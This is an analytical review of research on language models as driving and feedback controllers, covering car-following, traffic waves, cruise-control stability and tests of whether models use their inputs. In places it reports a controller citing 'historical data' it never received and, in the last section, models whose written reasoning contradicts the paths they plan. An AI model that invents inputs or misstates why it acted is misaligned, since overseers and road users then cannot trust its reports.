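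The driving style gives some further support. When the previous plan was removed from its prompt, o3 began to respond to relative speed as people do. The same change made Gemini less human-like, and its speed no longer changed in the steady stretches typical of human drivers. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that the earlier plan had kept o3 on a course when the other car's movement required a new one. A follower with the same habit might keep its planned speed for a second or two after the leader started to brake.

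### Slow driving on a simulated highway

Over-caution is more obvious in the highway tests in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The tests used Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, two open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. For each decision, the model receives the car's speed and the TTC in its own lane and in the lanes to either side. It answers with one digit that stands for speed up, slow down, change lane left, change lane right, or do nothing. Conventional controllers carry out the action.

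The prompt puts safety first, defines any TTC below two seconds as dangerous, and sets a target speed of around 30 m/s when that is safe. Each model drove 100 episodes in each of three settings. For comparison, Anvar and colleagues trained a conventional controller in the same simulator using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward).

| Setting | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B | Trained controller |
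|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 13% crashed, 22.3 m/s | 9% crashed, 20.7 m/s | 11% crashed, 26.8 m/s |
| Highway, lighter simulation | 28% crashed, 22.6 m/s | 6% crashed, 20.5 m/s | 21% crashed, 26.4 m/s |
| Merge | 69% crashed, 25.6 m/s | 25% crashed, 21.4 m/s | 27% crashed, 27.4 m/s |

Anvar and colleagues report speed as a score from 0 (20 m/s or less) to 1 (30 m/s or more). Gemma's scores are as low as 0.05, which is an average of 20.5 m/s. Gemma drove near the bottom of this range and never changed lanes, so its highway results are close to a test of car-following.

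It crashed in 6% to 9% of episodes, a rate far too high for a real road, but on the simulated highway it still did better than the trained controller. Its slow speed probably explains much of this. As Anvar and colleagues point out, the surrounding traffic pulls ahead of a slow car, leaving it with little to hit. A car that always chose to slow down might have scored just as well, so constant policies like this are useful baselines. On a real highway, faster cars would also keep approaching from behind. A driver travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a car travelling at 20.5 m/s, has a little over six seconds to react.

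Anvar and colleagues say the models systematically ignored the instruction to keep their speed up. But part of the caution came from the prompt, which allows slowing down "when unsure". The paper's sample cases are better evidence that the models were more cautious than the prompt called for. At 25 m/s with a time to collision of six seconds in the lane ahead, the rules permitted acceleration, but both models chose to do nothing. When the time to collision was one second in the car's own lane and four seconds in the lane to the right, the rules favored changing lanes, but both models slowed down instead.

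The bias persisted in a further experiment in which Gemma did not drive but only scored a conventional controller's actions during training. The resulting controllers finished 84% to 100% of episodes without a crash, but all of them drove more slowly than any controller trained without a language model.

Low speed did not prevent crashes in the merge setting, where even Gemma crashed in a quarter of episodes. Anvar and colleagues suspect that the input is the cause. It gives the model three TTC values and a speed, but not turn signals or the merging car's exact position, so the model cannot take them into account.

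### The same model on a heater

Qwen3-14B, which crashed in 69% of those merges, did very well in a different control task. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models use a heater and a fan to keep the air in a small enclosure at a changing target temperature. Each model gave one command per minute for about six hours. Qwen's average error was 0.086 °C, lower than the larger GPT-4o's. The two smallest models left the fan on and the heater low, and the enclosure stayed several degrees too cold.

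*Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a similar job in a physical greenhouse with a live plant, and found that it followed the target temperature reasonably well from a prompt alone. Together, these experiments show that a capable general-purpose model can run a feedback loop without training on the task.

The heater tests are weak evidence about braking, because a heater controller has much more time to correct mistakes. In Østensen and colleagues' tests, a mid-sized model, Mistral 7B, lagged 15 to 20 minutes behind the target temperature and still had an average error below 1 °C. The following car in the worked example has six seconds to correct a mistake, while a single control step on the heater lasts a minute.

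Temperature is also easier to control. The heater's power directly sets how fast the air warms, so a controller that heats in proportion to how far the air is below the target will settle close to it. The prompt in Østensen and colleagues' study comes close to stating this rule when it instructs the model to use smaller control values when the error is small. The same rule fails for a follower that uses the pedals to hold a fixed gap, because acceleration changes the gap only by changing the speed. A follower that accelerated in proportion to the error in the gap would still be going too fast when it reached the right distance. It would overshoot, drop back and overshoot again. To settle, it also has to respond to the closing speed.

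Some of the heater controller's failures would matter much more in a car. In one greenhouse run, the controller's lookup of earlier data failed, and it commanded 75% heat with the fan on, citing "historical data" it had never received. Rasheed and colleagues note that the error is obvious from a glance at the log. In a greenhouse there is time to check the log and correct the mistake with the next command, but a car might already be accelerating toward the one ahead because of an invented reading.

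Adding a goal to the prompt can also displace the main one. When Østensen and colleagues told the models to make low heater use their top priority, Qwen and GPT-4o met both goals. Mistral almost stopped heating and tried to control the temperature with the fan, and its average error rose to 6.5 °C.

### Single followers and hard braking

*Can Large Language Models Enable Sustainable Driving Behavior?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model as an energy-saving controller for a following car, in a detailed simulation of a campus with road slopes and realistic vehicle physics. The car used 4.16% less energy on average than one under a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that it remained safe.

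This was a few-shot test, so it does not show what the model would have done without the examples in its prompt. The model also gave only high-level commands, which other software turned into movement. An energy figure is weak evidence of how the car would handle an emergency, since gentle driving behind a steady leader saves energy whether or not the follower could stop in time.

Other work on single followers is scarce. Mohammad and colleagues cite two earlier studies of simple car-following with general-purpose models: the replay test by Chen and colleagues, and a 2026 paper by Gao, Zhang, Liu and Qi on step-by-step prompting for car-following in mixed traffic. Mohammad and colleagues consider the comparison with human drivers in these studies superficial.

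The obvious experiment is to put a prompted model behind a leader that brakes hard, but a limited search found no such test. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* provides a design for it, with braking tests in the same simulator that Anvar and colleagues used. A language model could replace the paper's IDM followers, whose settings range from timid to aggressive so that some scenes start with short gaps. The software records any contact and also the smallest gap, which distinguishes a follower that stopped with 10 m to spare from one that stopped with 10 cm.

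The merging study could not have tested how a model responds to a leader braking hard, because its cars can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s². At that rate a car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, while a leader braking at 6 m/s² stops in 33 m. Even with a perfect controller, the follower would hit the leader unless it started at least 47 m behind. If both cars could brake fully, the timing of decisions would become the main limit. A model that decides once per second may have just chosen to hold its speed when the leader brakes. At 20 m/s the follower would then travel up to 20 m before reacting, more than twice the average gap that o3 kept at the merge.

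## Simulations in which many cars are driven by language models

A controller that never hits the car ahead can still disrupt the traffic behind it. Suppose the first car in a line briefly slows by 1 m/s. The driver behind reacts a little late, after the gap has shrunk, and has to slow by 1.1 m/s to restore it. If every driver slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the 22nd follower slows by 8 m/s, enough to bring traffic at 30 km/h almost to a standstill.

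*Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) points out that string stability, the damping of such disturbances, does not by itself guarantee that cars avoid collisions.

### Human drivers on a ring road

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan asked 22 people to drive steadily around a 230 m circular track at 30 km/h. The track had no bottleneck, and the cars started out evenly spaced. Within a few minutes a jam formed and travelled backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h. A ring suits such experiments because a disturbance comes back to the car that started it, so a few cars can stand in for a long line.

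In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) varied the number of cars on a 314 m ring inside a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more, so the threshold lay between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. Driving style also mattered. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as the ring filled up, even with 40 cars.

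### Twenty-two cars and one language model

Qi and Guan rebuilt the 2008 experiment in simulation, with a language model in place of each driver. They used GLM-4-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model chose a change in speed for each car every half-second, subject to the safety layer. With 22 cars on the ring, each 4.5 m long, the average gap was 5.95 m. At the starting speed of 8.33 m/s (30 km/h), that gap is a time headway of 0.71 s.

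Stop-and-go waves formed within about 30 to 50 seconds. Over three runs of 300 simulated seconds, the mean speed was 5.44 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2.12 m/s. When the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) drove all 22 cars instead, they settled at 7.81 m/s, with a standard deviation under 0.001 m/s. The waves therefore cut traffic flow around the ring by 30%.

The waves moved backwards at about 19 km/h, close to the 20 km/h of the human jam. Qi and Guan note that wave speed is a property of the traffic mechanics, not of the language model, so this match does not show that the model drives like a person.

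They then mixed model-driven cars with IDM cars to see how few model-driven cars could start a jam. None of the 3 runs with two model-driven cars became congested, compared with 3 of 10 runs with four, 6 of 11 with five, and all 10 with six. It took more model-driven cars to start a jam on an emptier ring, where each car has more room to absorb its neighbors' changes of speed.

| Cars on the ring | Cars per km | Average gap | Model-driven cars at the threshold |
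|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.5 | 18.5 m | none found, even with all 10 |
| 14 | 60.9 | 11.9 m | 11 |
| 18 | 78.3 | 8.3 m | 9 |
| 22 | 95.7 | 5.95 m | 5 |

Near misses also increased, by a factor of 2.6 when the number of model-driven cars rose from five to six. But the count partly reflects slow traffic, because it goes up by one for every tenth of a second that a car spends less than 2.5 m behind its leader. With this study's settings, an IDM car driving steadily at 5 m/s in a queue keeps a gap of about 2.1 m, so it would add ten near misses every second.

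### The six controls

Qi and Guan ran six control experiments to rule out familiar causes of traffic waves. In five, a conventional formula drove all the cars, and in the sixth, they varied the language model's temperature (its randomness setting).

| What drove the 22 cars | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Language model, temperature 0.6 | 2.12 |
| Language model, temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.97 to 2.18 |
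| IDM with random accelerations | 0.157 |
| IDM with random accelerations that persist for about half a second | 0.366 |
| IDM with different settings in each car | under 0.001 |
| IDM reacting half a second late | under 0.001 |
| Optimal Velocity Model, worst run | 0.035 |

The gap between the language model and everything else is very large, and stronger random accelerations did not close it. With random accelerations of 1.5 m/s², half of IDM's maximum acceleration, the standard deviation reached only 0.26 m/s.

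The comparison is less informative than it looks. Qi and Guan say that every car in their simulations, whatever drives it, receives small random accelerations of 0.2 m/s². By their own measurements, noise of that size should give an IDM fleet a standard deviation of about 0.035 m/s. Several controls had standard deviations under 0.001 m/s, so they apparently ran without the noise. Without any disturbance, cars that start out evenly spaced can stay evenly spaced even when the system is unstable.

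The other detail is the IDM settings. The target time headway was only 0.3 s, while the minimum in the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC) is 0.8 s. This short headway let the IDM cars drive at 94% of their desired speed even on a crowded ring, and the formula's open-road term then holds each car close to that speed whatever its neighbors do. In the standard stability condition, f_v² − f_l² is more than 3 while 2f_s is only 0.46, so disturbances die out quickly.

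With the more ordinary parameters of the worked example, including a headway of 1.5 s, IDM cars on this ring would settle at about 2.6 m/s. The two sides of the condition would then be 0.62 and 0.67, so small disturbances would slowly grow. The smooth IDM baseline in this experiment is therefore partly due to a headway that no production car would use.

### Is random sampling the cause?

Qi and Guan call the mechanism behind the waves "Sustained Heterogeneity". They propose that the model keeps giving different commands to cars in similar situations, which gradually shrinks some of the gaps between cars until one is small enough that hard braking sets off a wave.

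Their main example comes from ten seconds into one run, when three cars were all driving at 8.3 m/s.

| Car | Gap | Closing speed | Change in speed the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 m | 0.06 m/s | −0.1 m/s |
| 2 | 5.21 m | 0.43 m/s | −0.1 m/s |
| 3 | 5.01 m | 0.30 m/s | +0.5 m/s |

The model commanded the car with the smallest gap to speed up. The stated reason was to reach the target speed, though the car was already within about 0.03 m/s of it.

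It is harder to say how common such contradictions are. Qi and Guan found at least one pair of similar cars with opposite commands in 107 of 600 decision cycles, or 18%. But 22 cars make 231 pairs, and a cycle counted if even one pair received opposite commands. Their definition of "similar" also considers only the gap and the closing speed, not each car's own speed. If one car is driving at 4 m/s and another at 9 m/s, opposite commands are sensible when the target is 8.33 m/s.

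The role of randomness is the least clear part of the explanation. Qi and Guan rule out sampling temperature as the cause of the waves, because a ninefold increase changed the standard deviation of speed by only about 11%. Yet they also name random variation between calls to the model as the "seed" of the waves. These claims are compatible because a small disturbance in an unstable system grows until something limits it, so its initial size affects how soon the waves appear but has little effect on how large they become. The temperature test therefore cannot show whether the waves would form without the model's randomness, particularly as some randomness remained even at the lowest setting, 0.1.

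One of their own runs suggests that it may not be. At the first decision, all 22 cars had the same speed and gap, and the model commanded them all to hold steady. The commands first differed half a second later, when the cars' speeds differed by about 0.05 m/s, roughly what the random accelerations would produce in that time. The variances Qi and Guan report for this moment imply a correlation of −0.63 between a car's speed and its command, meaning that slower cars tended to receive commands to speed up. A good part of the variation in the commands was therefore a response to real differences between the cars.

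None of the six controls sent random or shuffled commands through the safety layer. The noise controls added noise to the acceleration that IDM computed for every car. IDM corrects the gap at every step, so random errors have little chance to build up. In a model-driven car, IDM takes over only when the gap is below 2.5 m and shrinking. The noise controls therefore changed the source of the variation and also added a gap controller that was always on.

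Shuffling the recorded commands among the cars and sending them through the same safety layer would separate these two effects. If similar waves still formed, they would not depend on how the model responds to traffic. The test would run quickly and need no new calls to the model. Qi and Guan suggest another missing control, in which all the cars share one target speed.

### A simpler explanation

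The model may just be poor at controlling the gap. Qi and Guan did not test this simpler possibility, but their published design and logs suggest it. The analysis below is inferred from their numbers.

In 47% of the 39,600 logged decisions, the model chose to hold steady or to change only its desired gap. Neither choice affects a car's speed in normal driving, because the desired gap matters only once IDM takes over. Suppose a car at 8 m/s is 5.95 m behind a leader at 7.5 m/s. An IDM car with the study's settings would already be braking gently, at 0.7 m/s². If the model keeps choosing to hold steady, the car keeps its speed for seven seconds, until the gap reaches 2.5 m. IDM then takes over and the car suddenly brakes at about 6 m/s², which forces the car behind to respond.

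The model would have 14 chances to act during those seven seconds, and it adjusted the speed in just over half of all decisions. But its adjustments were coarse, averaging 1.2 m/s, more than twice the speed difference in this example.

The prompt may have encouraged this behavior. In it, Qi and Guan told the model that any gap is fine as long as it does not feel too close, that a brake light ahead does not always call for braking, and that it should keep creeping forward when the leader slows. A driver who follows this advice will let gaps drift. Qi and Guan used the same prompt in every experiment, so they cannot tell how much of the result comes from its wording.

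A model that always answered "no change" would also fail to keep the traffic even. The random accelerations alone would make the cars' speeds drift apart by about 0.5 m/s within a minute, until some gaps became short enough for the safety layer to brake. But this fleet would slow down and mostly stay slow, because little would speed it up again. Stop-and-go waves also need cars that accelerate back toward the target, and GLM-4-Flash supplied plenty of acceleration. When it adjusted the speed, it chose to speed up 67% of the time and to slow down 31%.

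The waves could therefore arise because the model pushes each car toward 30 km/h and the safety layer does much of the braking, late and hard. A few lines of ordinary code could imitate that behavior. If that code produced the same waves, the problem would be loose gap control in general, and little about it would be specific to language models.

### Collisions with a weaker safety layer

Qi and Guan also tested a weakened safety layer. They ran each version once and reported the collision counts only in their supplementary material.

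| Safety layer | Recorded collisions | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2.11 |
| "Soft" | 84 | 1.98 |
| "Minimal" | 7,848 | 3.00 |

They do not define a collision or explain exactly what the two weaker versions leave in place. If the 7,848 collisions were separate crashes, each car would have crashed more than once a second for five minutes. The software far more likely counted collisions the way it counted near misses, once per car for every tenth of a second. In that case, cars were in contact or overlapping for about 12% of the total driving time with the minimal layer, and for a total of 8.4 seconds with the soft one. The number of separate crashes is unknown, but the model clearly did not keep the cars apart by itself, although its prompt included an instruction never to hit the leader.

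The zero in the first row also needs caution, because some collisions may have been avoided only through braking that real cars cannot do. Besides the braking rules, the simulator has what Qi and Guan call a "hard wall", which cuts a car's speed to 0.5 m/s when the gap falls below 0.2 m. For a car travelling at 5 m/s, that means braking at 45 m/s² for a tenth of a second, several times what real brakes and tires can do. Qi and Guan do not report how often this rule took effect.

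The same test also provides evidence, though only weak evidence, against the proposed explanation of the waves. If the safety layer amplifies small differences into waves, weakening it should have made the traffic smoother. Instead, the soft version made almost no difference, and speeds varied more with the minimal version. The evidence is weak because speeds mean little once simulated cars are driving through each other.

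### How far the threshold carries over

Qi and Guan propose their thresholds as a guide for regulators and warn that one model-driven car in four is enough to destabilize dense city traffic. Their own check on a longer ring undermines that figure. They doubled the ring to 460 m and used 44 cars to keep the density the same. With the model driving 27% of the cars, none of three runs became congested, whereas all ten runs on the shorter ring had.

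Their explanation is that a wave on the longer ring passes through twice as many IDM cars, which damp it, before it returns to its source. But it also passes through twice as many model-driven cars. The runs may instead have been too short, because a wave takes about 88 seconds to travel around the longer ring and so completes only three or four laps in 300 seconds, compared with about seven on the original ring. In either case, the threshold depends on the length of the ring, and a wave does not return to its source on an open road.

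Qi and Guan's comparison with human drivers has a similar problem. They conclude that model-driven traffic breaks down at 50 to 60 cars per kilometre and human-driven traffic at 80 to 90, but the human figure comes from the 314 m ring, and their test suggests that a longer ring is more stable.

The ring also tests only low speeds. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) cites experiments indicating that traffic tends to be unstable below about 8 to 11 m/s. The cars on the ring started at 8.33 m/s, so the results are a poor guide to highway traffic.

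All the results come from one model and one prompt in Chinese. A newer or larger model might regulate the gap much better or fail in another way. Most conditions had three runs, and only those near the threshold had 10 or 11. In their literature search, Qi and Guan found only one other study with several model-driven cars in a physical traffic simulation, *CoMAL*, where IDM computes the acceleration.

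The simulator also paused until the model answered, so commands took effect with no delay in simulated time, and a full run took 120 to 180 times as long as the period it simulated. Korbmacher and colleagues find that string stability depends heavily on response time, so the waves could be worse if the cars kept moving while the model computed its answer.

### Production cruise control and human traffic

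Creating waves does not by itself set language models apart from the systems already on the road. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from 2018 and found all seven string unstable. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a simple formula to each car's behavior:

acceleration = k₁(s − η − t_h v) + k₂(v_l − v)

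Here s is the gap, v the car's speed and v_l the leader's speed. The system is designed to keep a standstill gap η plus a time headway t_h, and the weights k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts to gap errors and speed differences. The fitted version also includes a delay in the measurements of the gap and the leader's speed.

To check the result on the road, Gunter and colleagues had seven identical cars follow a leader in a line. A 6 mph slowdown at the front grew to 25 mph at the back, where the last car's cruise control switched off. Korbmacher and colleagues give the final figure as 19 mph. Growth from 6 to 25 mph over seven followers averages about 23% per car, which a driver might never notice.

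String-unstable cars do not amplify every disturbance. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable at both its shortest and longest following settings, but in simulation a moderately long line of these cars damped some disturbances.

An engineer can calculate how to make a formula like this stable, but no such calculation is possible for a prompt. Gunter and colleagues give an unstable example with a headway of 1.5 s and both weights at 0.2. Without the delay, f_v² − f_l² is 0.5² − 0.2² = 0.21, well below the 0.4 that stability requires. Raising either k₂ to about 0.52 or the headway to about 2.3 s would meet the condition.

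Automated cars can also smooth traffic. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), waves formed among 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m ring, and controlling one of the cars was enough to damp them. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, that car kept a long time gap behind the car ahead.

The evidence on whether human drivers damp waves or create them is more mixed than the ring experiments suggest. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a line of 25 human-driven cars on a straight road in Hefei, China, in which small disturbances faded and no wave formed. They then simulated 24 ACC cars behind the same leader. At almost the same mean speed, the standard deviation of speed was 5.9 km/h for the human-driven cars and 31.4 km/h for the ACC cars.

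This comparison probably makes ACC look worse than it is, since it sets real drivers against a simulation of one calibrated system. The simulated cars' typical acceleration was 6.2 m/s², although the software limited commands to 3 m/s². Zhou and colleagues attribute the excess to hard braking in the waves, but a production system designed for comfort would hardly drive like this. Human drivers didn't always damp disturbances either. In another of the Hefei runs, the standard deviation of their speeds was 26.8 km/h, and cars were almost at a standstill 15% of the time. An earlier 25-car experiment, *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, also found large swings in speed toward the rear of the line. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some cars at the back occasionally stopped.

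Zhou and colleagues believe that variation between drivers helps to damp waves, but they distinguish this variation from random noise. Above roughly 24 km/h, people's longer following distances grow faster than their speed, and the extra room absorbs small slowdowns before they reach the next car. A language model's variability would not necessarily have the same effect. In the three-car example it was less helpful, because the model's command to speed up went to the car with the least room.

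## Checks on whether the model uses what it is shown

If a test mainly rewards avoiding collisions, a controller that always slows down can do well without perceiving anything. This may partly explain the results of the over-cautious highway models that Anvar and colleagues tested. A tester can check for this by scoring simple controllers that ignore the input, and by changing the input to see whether the model's commands change.

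In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 32,874 calls to vision-language models that had to control simulated drones and ground vehicles from images. In most of the tests, the model chose one of five actions: go straight, slow down, stop, move left or move right. A car-following model usually receives numbers rather than images, but a model can ignore either kind of input.

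### Controllers that see nothing

De Curtò and colleagues ran several constant policies, which always give the same command, for 32 episodes each in the highway simulator that Anvar and colleagues used.

| Controller | Episodes with a crash | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow down | 3.1% | 514 m |
| Scripted, with exact positions of other cars | 37.5% | 445 m |
| Random actions | 78.1% | 339 m |
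| Always move left | 87.5% | 211 m |
| Always move right | 100% | 197 m |
| Always go straight | 100% | 146 m |

A controller that always slowed down crashed once in 32 episodes, compared with 12 times for the scripted controller. It also covered the most distance, because the simulator's slowest setting is about 20 m/s and the other controllers' crashes cut their episodes short.

De Curtò and colleagues call the scripted controller a weak reference because it drives straight at high speed by default and crashes. A better script might well have beaten the constant policy. Even so, a 3% crash rate in this simulator would not have been evidence about a language model's perception.

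They then tested six models small enough to run locally. Each had to estimate the gap to the lead vehicle and report whether a vehicle was close ahead. Each then drove 12 episodes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of close vehicles that the model recognizes and the share of other frames that it correctly reports as having no vehicle close ahead. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

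| Controller | Average error in the gap | Balanced accuracy, close vehicle | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image-reading program | 0.09 m | 1.00 | 2 of 12 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 6.2 m | 0.53 | 1 of 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.0 m | 0.64 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.1 m | 0.87 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3 m | 0.45 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 16.0 m | 0.86 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.7 m | 0.50 | 12 of 12 |

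The crash counts depended little on how well each controller perceived the road. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 recognized close vehicles about equally well, yet Gemma 4 crashed in eight episodes and Qwen3.5 in one. Qwen3.5 chose to slow down in 308 of its 310 decisions. The image-reading program, which measured the gap to within nine centimetres, crashed twice. Its accuracy also shows that the images contained enough information to judge the gap.

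A conventional planner can hide poor perception in the same way. In another experiment, Gemma 4 suggested a maneuver once a second to a planner that already knew where every obstacle was. The vehicle reached its goal in 8 of 25 runs with Gemma 4's suggestions, 14 with random suggestions and 23 with none. It never collided in the Gemma 4 runs, but that was because the planner avoided the obstacles.

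### Changing the picture

For the input tests, de Curtò and colleagues took 144 frames from the simulator and sent them to five models hosted on remote servers. Each model received eight versions of every frame: the real frame, the same frame again, a grey rectangle, random colored pixels, another frame from the same scenario, a frame from a different scenario, no image, and the frame mirrored left to right. The written prompt stayed the same.

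Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the best results. It stopped at a median gap of 5.0 m, slowed down at 26.8 m and moved left at 33.2 m. It stopped every time it received a grey image, random pixels or no image, which is sensible with no view of the road. However, none of its 50 "left" commands changed to "right" when the frame was mirrored, and it never chose "right" in any condition. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that "left" meant only that the road ahead was clear.

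MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its answer on every frame when grey replaced the road, so it did react to the image. But it chose to slow down on 142 of the 144 real frames, whatever the gap, so a blank-image test alone would have been misleading.

Kimi-K3 often changed its action even when it received the identical image a second time. Its action differed from the original on 79% of these repeats and on 77% of the grey images, so there was no sign that removing the picture had any effect. A standard statistical test had still found the change on grey images highly significant. The sampling temperature was zero, so that setting does not guarantee repeatable commands from a hosted model.

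When Kimi-K3 had a lower limit on the length of its answers, it ran out of room before giving a command in 60% of calls. The random behavior appeared under the settings that fixed this, and De Curtò and colleagues don't claim that the model is inherently random. They ran the whole set of tests twice, half an hour apart, and reached the same verdict on each of the five models both times.

Warning a model against repeating one action can make it do so more often. With the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's most common action made up 37% of its answers. After de Curtò and colleagues added a warning that earlier controllers had failed by repeating one action, the figure rose to 93%.

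Models behave similarly with photographs of real roads. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that many models answered driving questions about as accurately with completely black images as with the real ones. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7%. PaliGemma was right about two-thirds of the time, whether the correct answer was yes or no. SmolVLM got 86% right when the answer was no but only 44% when it was yes, because it tended to answer no.

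Gangisetty and colleagues also added fog, rain or snow to pictures taken in clear weather. On average, the models changed their answers only 29% of the time. Some unchanged answers were presumably correct, since not every question depends on the weather.

### Two models voting on hazards

The local models' ability to recognize a close vehicle was useful. De Curtò and colleagues used 16 frames to choose two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and a voting rule. Each model judged both the original frame and its mirror image, and two of the four votes were enough to label the frame a hazard. On the other 272 frames, the balanced accuracy was 0.954, with a 95% interval from 0.895 to 0.990.

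The published rates imply that 212 of these frames showed a hazard. The vote missed nine of them and raised three false alarms on the other 60 frames. Gemma 4 alone, given only the original frames, missed 38 hazards.

Letting the system abstain on a two-two tie raises its balanced accuracy to 0.973, but this score makes the system look safer than it is. Ties had already counted as hazards, so the system still misses the same nine hazards. Abstaining removes the three false alarms and leaves 45 real hazards to some other controller.

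These results support using such models to warn of hazards alongside another system, but not as controllers, because a yes-or-no warning does not set how hard to brake. A still frame also can't show the closing speed, so a car 10 m ahead looks the same whether it is pulling away or braking. The frames were top-down drawings from a simulator, with a legend and a ruler added to help the models. The image-reading program classified every frame correctly, but it works only with that simulator's graphics. De Curtò and colleagues have not yet tested the vote on images from a real camera.

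### The same tests for a text prompt

A tester can change the numbers in a car-following prompt, as de Curtò and colleagues changed the picture. For each change, the tester needs to state in advance how a sound controller must respond and how a controller that ignores its input would score. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) lists several existing tests of AI models that don't state how a model that ignores its input would score.

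Under the rules given by Wang and colleagues, acceleration should rise with the gap and fall with the follower's speed and the closing speed, with everything else equal. The checks in the table use these rules, along with the repeated, blank and rewritten inputs.

| Change to the prompt | Response of a sound controller | Result for a constant policy |
|---|---|---|
| None; send it again | Nearly the same command | Pass |
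| Gap longer | Less braking or more acceleration | Fail |
| Closing speed changes sign | A clear change toward acceleration | Fail |
| Same quantities in other units | The same command | Pass |
| Readings missing | No ordinary command, so that a fallback takes over | Fail |

The first check reverses the sign of the closing speed. In the worked example, the follower drives at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at 15 m/s. If the leader's speed becomes 25 m/s, the gap is still 30 m, but it grows by 5 m every second instead of shrinking. The Intelligent Driver Model's command changes from −5.1 to +0.7 m/s², and that of the cruise controller described earlier from −1 to +1 m/s². Both switch from braking to accelerating, so the tester can check the direction of the language model's change without having to define one correct command. The tester also has to update every figure in the prompt that depends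 on the leader's speed, because a time to collision still given as six seconds would contradict the new speeds.

A language model could easily get the sign of the relative speed wrong. A positive value means that the gap is growing in Chen and colleagues' prompt but shrinking in Qi and Guan's. A model that assumed the wrong convention would accelerate when it should brake. *GenFollower* made this kind of mistake when it described a growing gap as a closing one. Models also have trouble with negation in ordinary language. When Gangisetty and colleagues put "not" into their weather questions, only one of the six models scored clearly above chance.

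The units test gives the 30 m gap as 3,000 cm and leaves the speeds unchanged. The situation is the same, so the language model's command should be too. If it converts the gap to 300 m by mistake, the danger will be hidden. At that gap, the Intelligent Driver Model would accelerate at 0.7 m/s² instead of braking at 5.1 m/s².

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) found this kind of error in one of five systems tested on word problems. When the quantities appeared in different units, Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. The other four systems lost at most 2.6 percentage points.

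Thresholds in a prompt add to the risk. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that models make more mistakes when two quantities in different units are nearly equal. *GenFollower* has a rule for gaps below 2.5 m, so the model would have to make this kind of comparison if the software reported the gap as 240 cm.

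Every test also needs repeated prompts. If DeepSeek gives its mistaken braking command one time in five, as in Wang and colleagues' example, two identical prompts will produce different commands 32% of the time. A tester who ran an original prompt and a changed one only once each could mistake such a difference for an effect of the change. Qi and Guan's model gave opposite commands to similar cars, and repeats would also show how many of these were due to chance.

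None of these car-following studies ran the tests on the language model itself, but Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained the small network to copy DeepSeek's answers, with and without a penalty for breaking the rules on gap and closing speed. The penalty raised the network's error relative to DeepSeek's accelerations from 21% to 30%, but lowered its gap error relative to real drivers from 6.3 m to 5.8 m. DeepSeek's answers probably broke the rules often enough to matter, though the penalty may also have helped by smoothing out random errors.

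### Does the written reasoning explain the command?

A model can use its input correctly and still give a false account of why it braked. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they then planned. They recorded a thousand unusual driving scenarios, such as road closures, accidents and construction zones, in a dataset called KITScenes LongTail. Ten models reasoned about the scenes in words and then planned a path for the car. A program extracted the steering and acceleration actions from the reasoning and checked whether the path matched them.

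In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, at least one of the four stated actions did not match the path. This is a strict measure, because a single mismatch is enough to count. Individual actions matched 50% to 77% of the time.

Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the stated actions or the original path made the better plan. They used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn the actions into a new path, and scored both paths from 0 to 10.

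| Model | Scenarios with full agreement | Individual actions that agree | Score of the model's own path | Score of the path built from its words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 71% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 61% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| Alpamayo 2 (trained for driving) | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |

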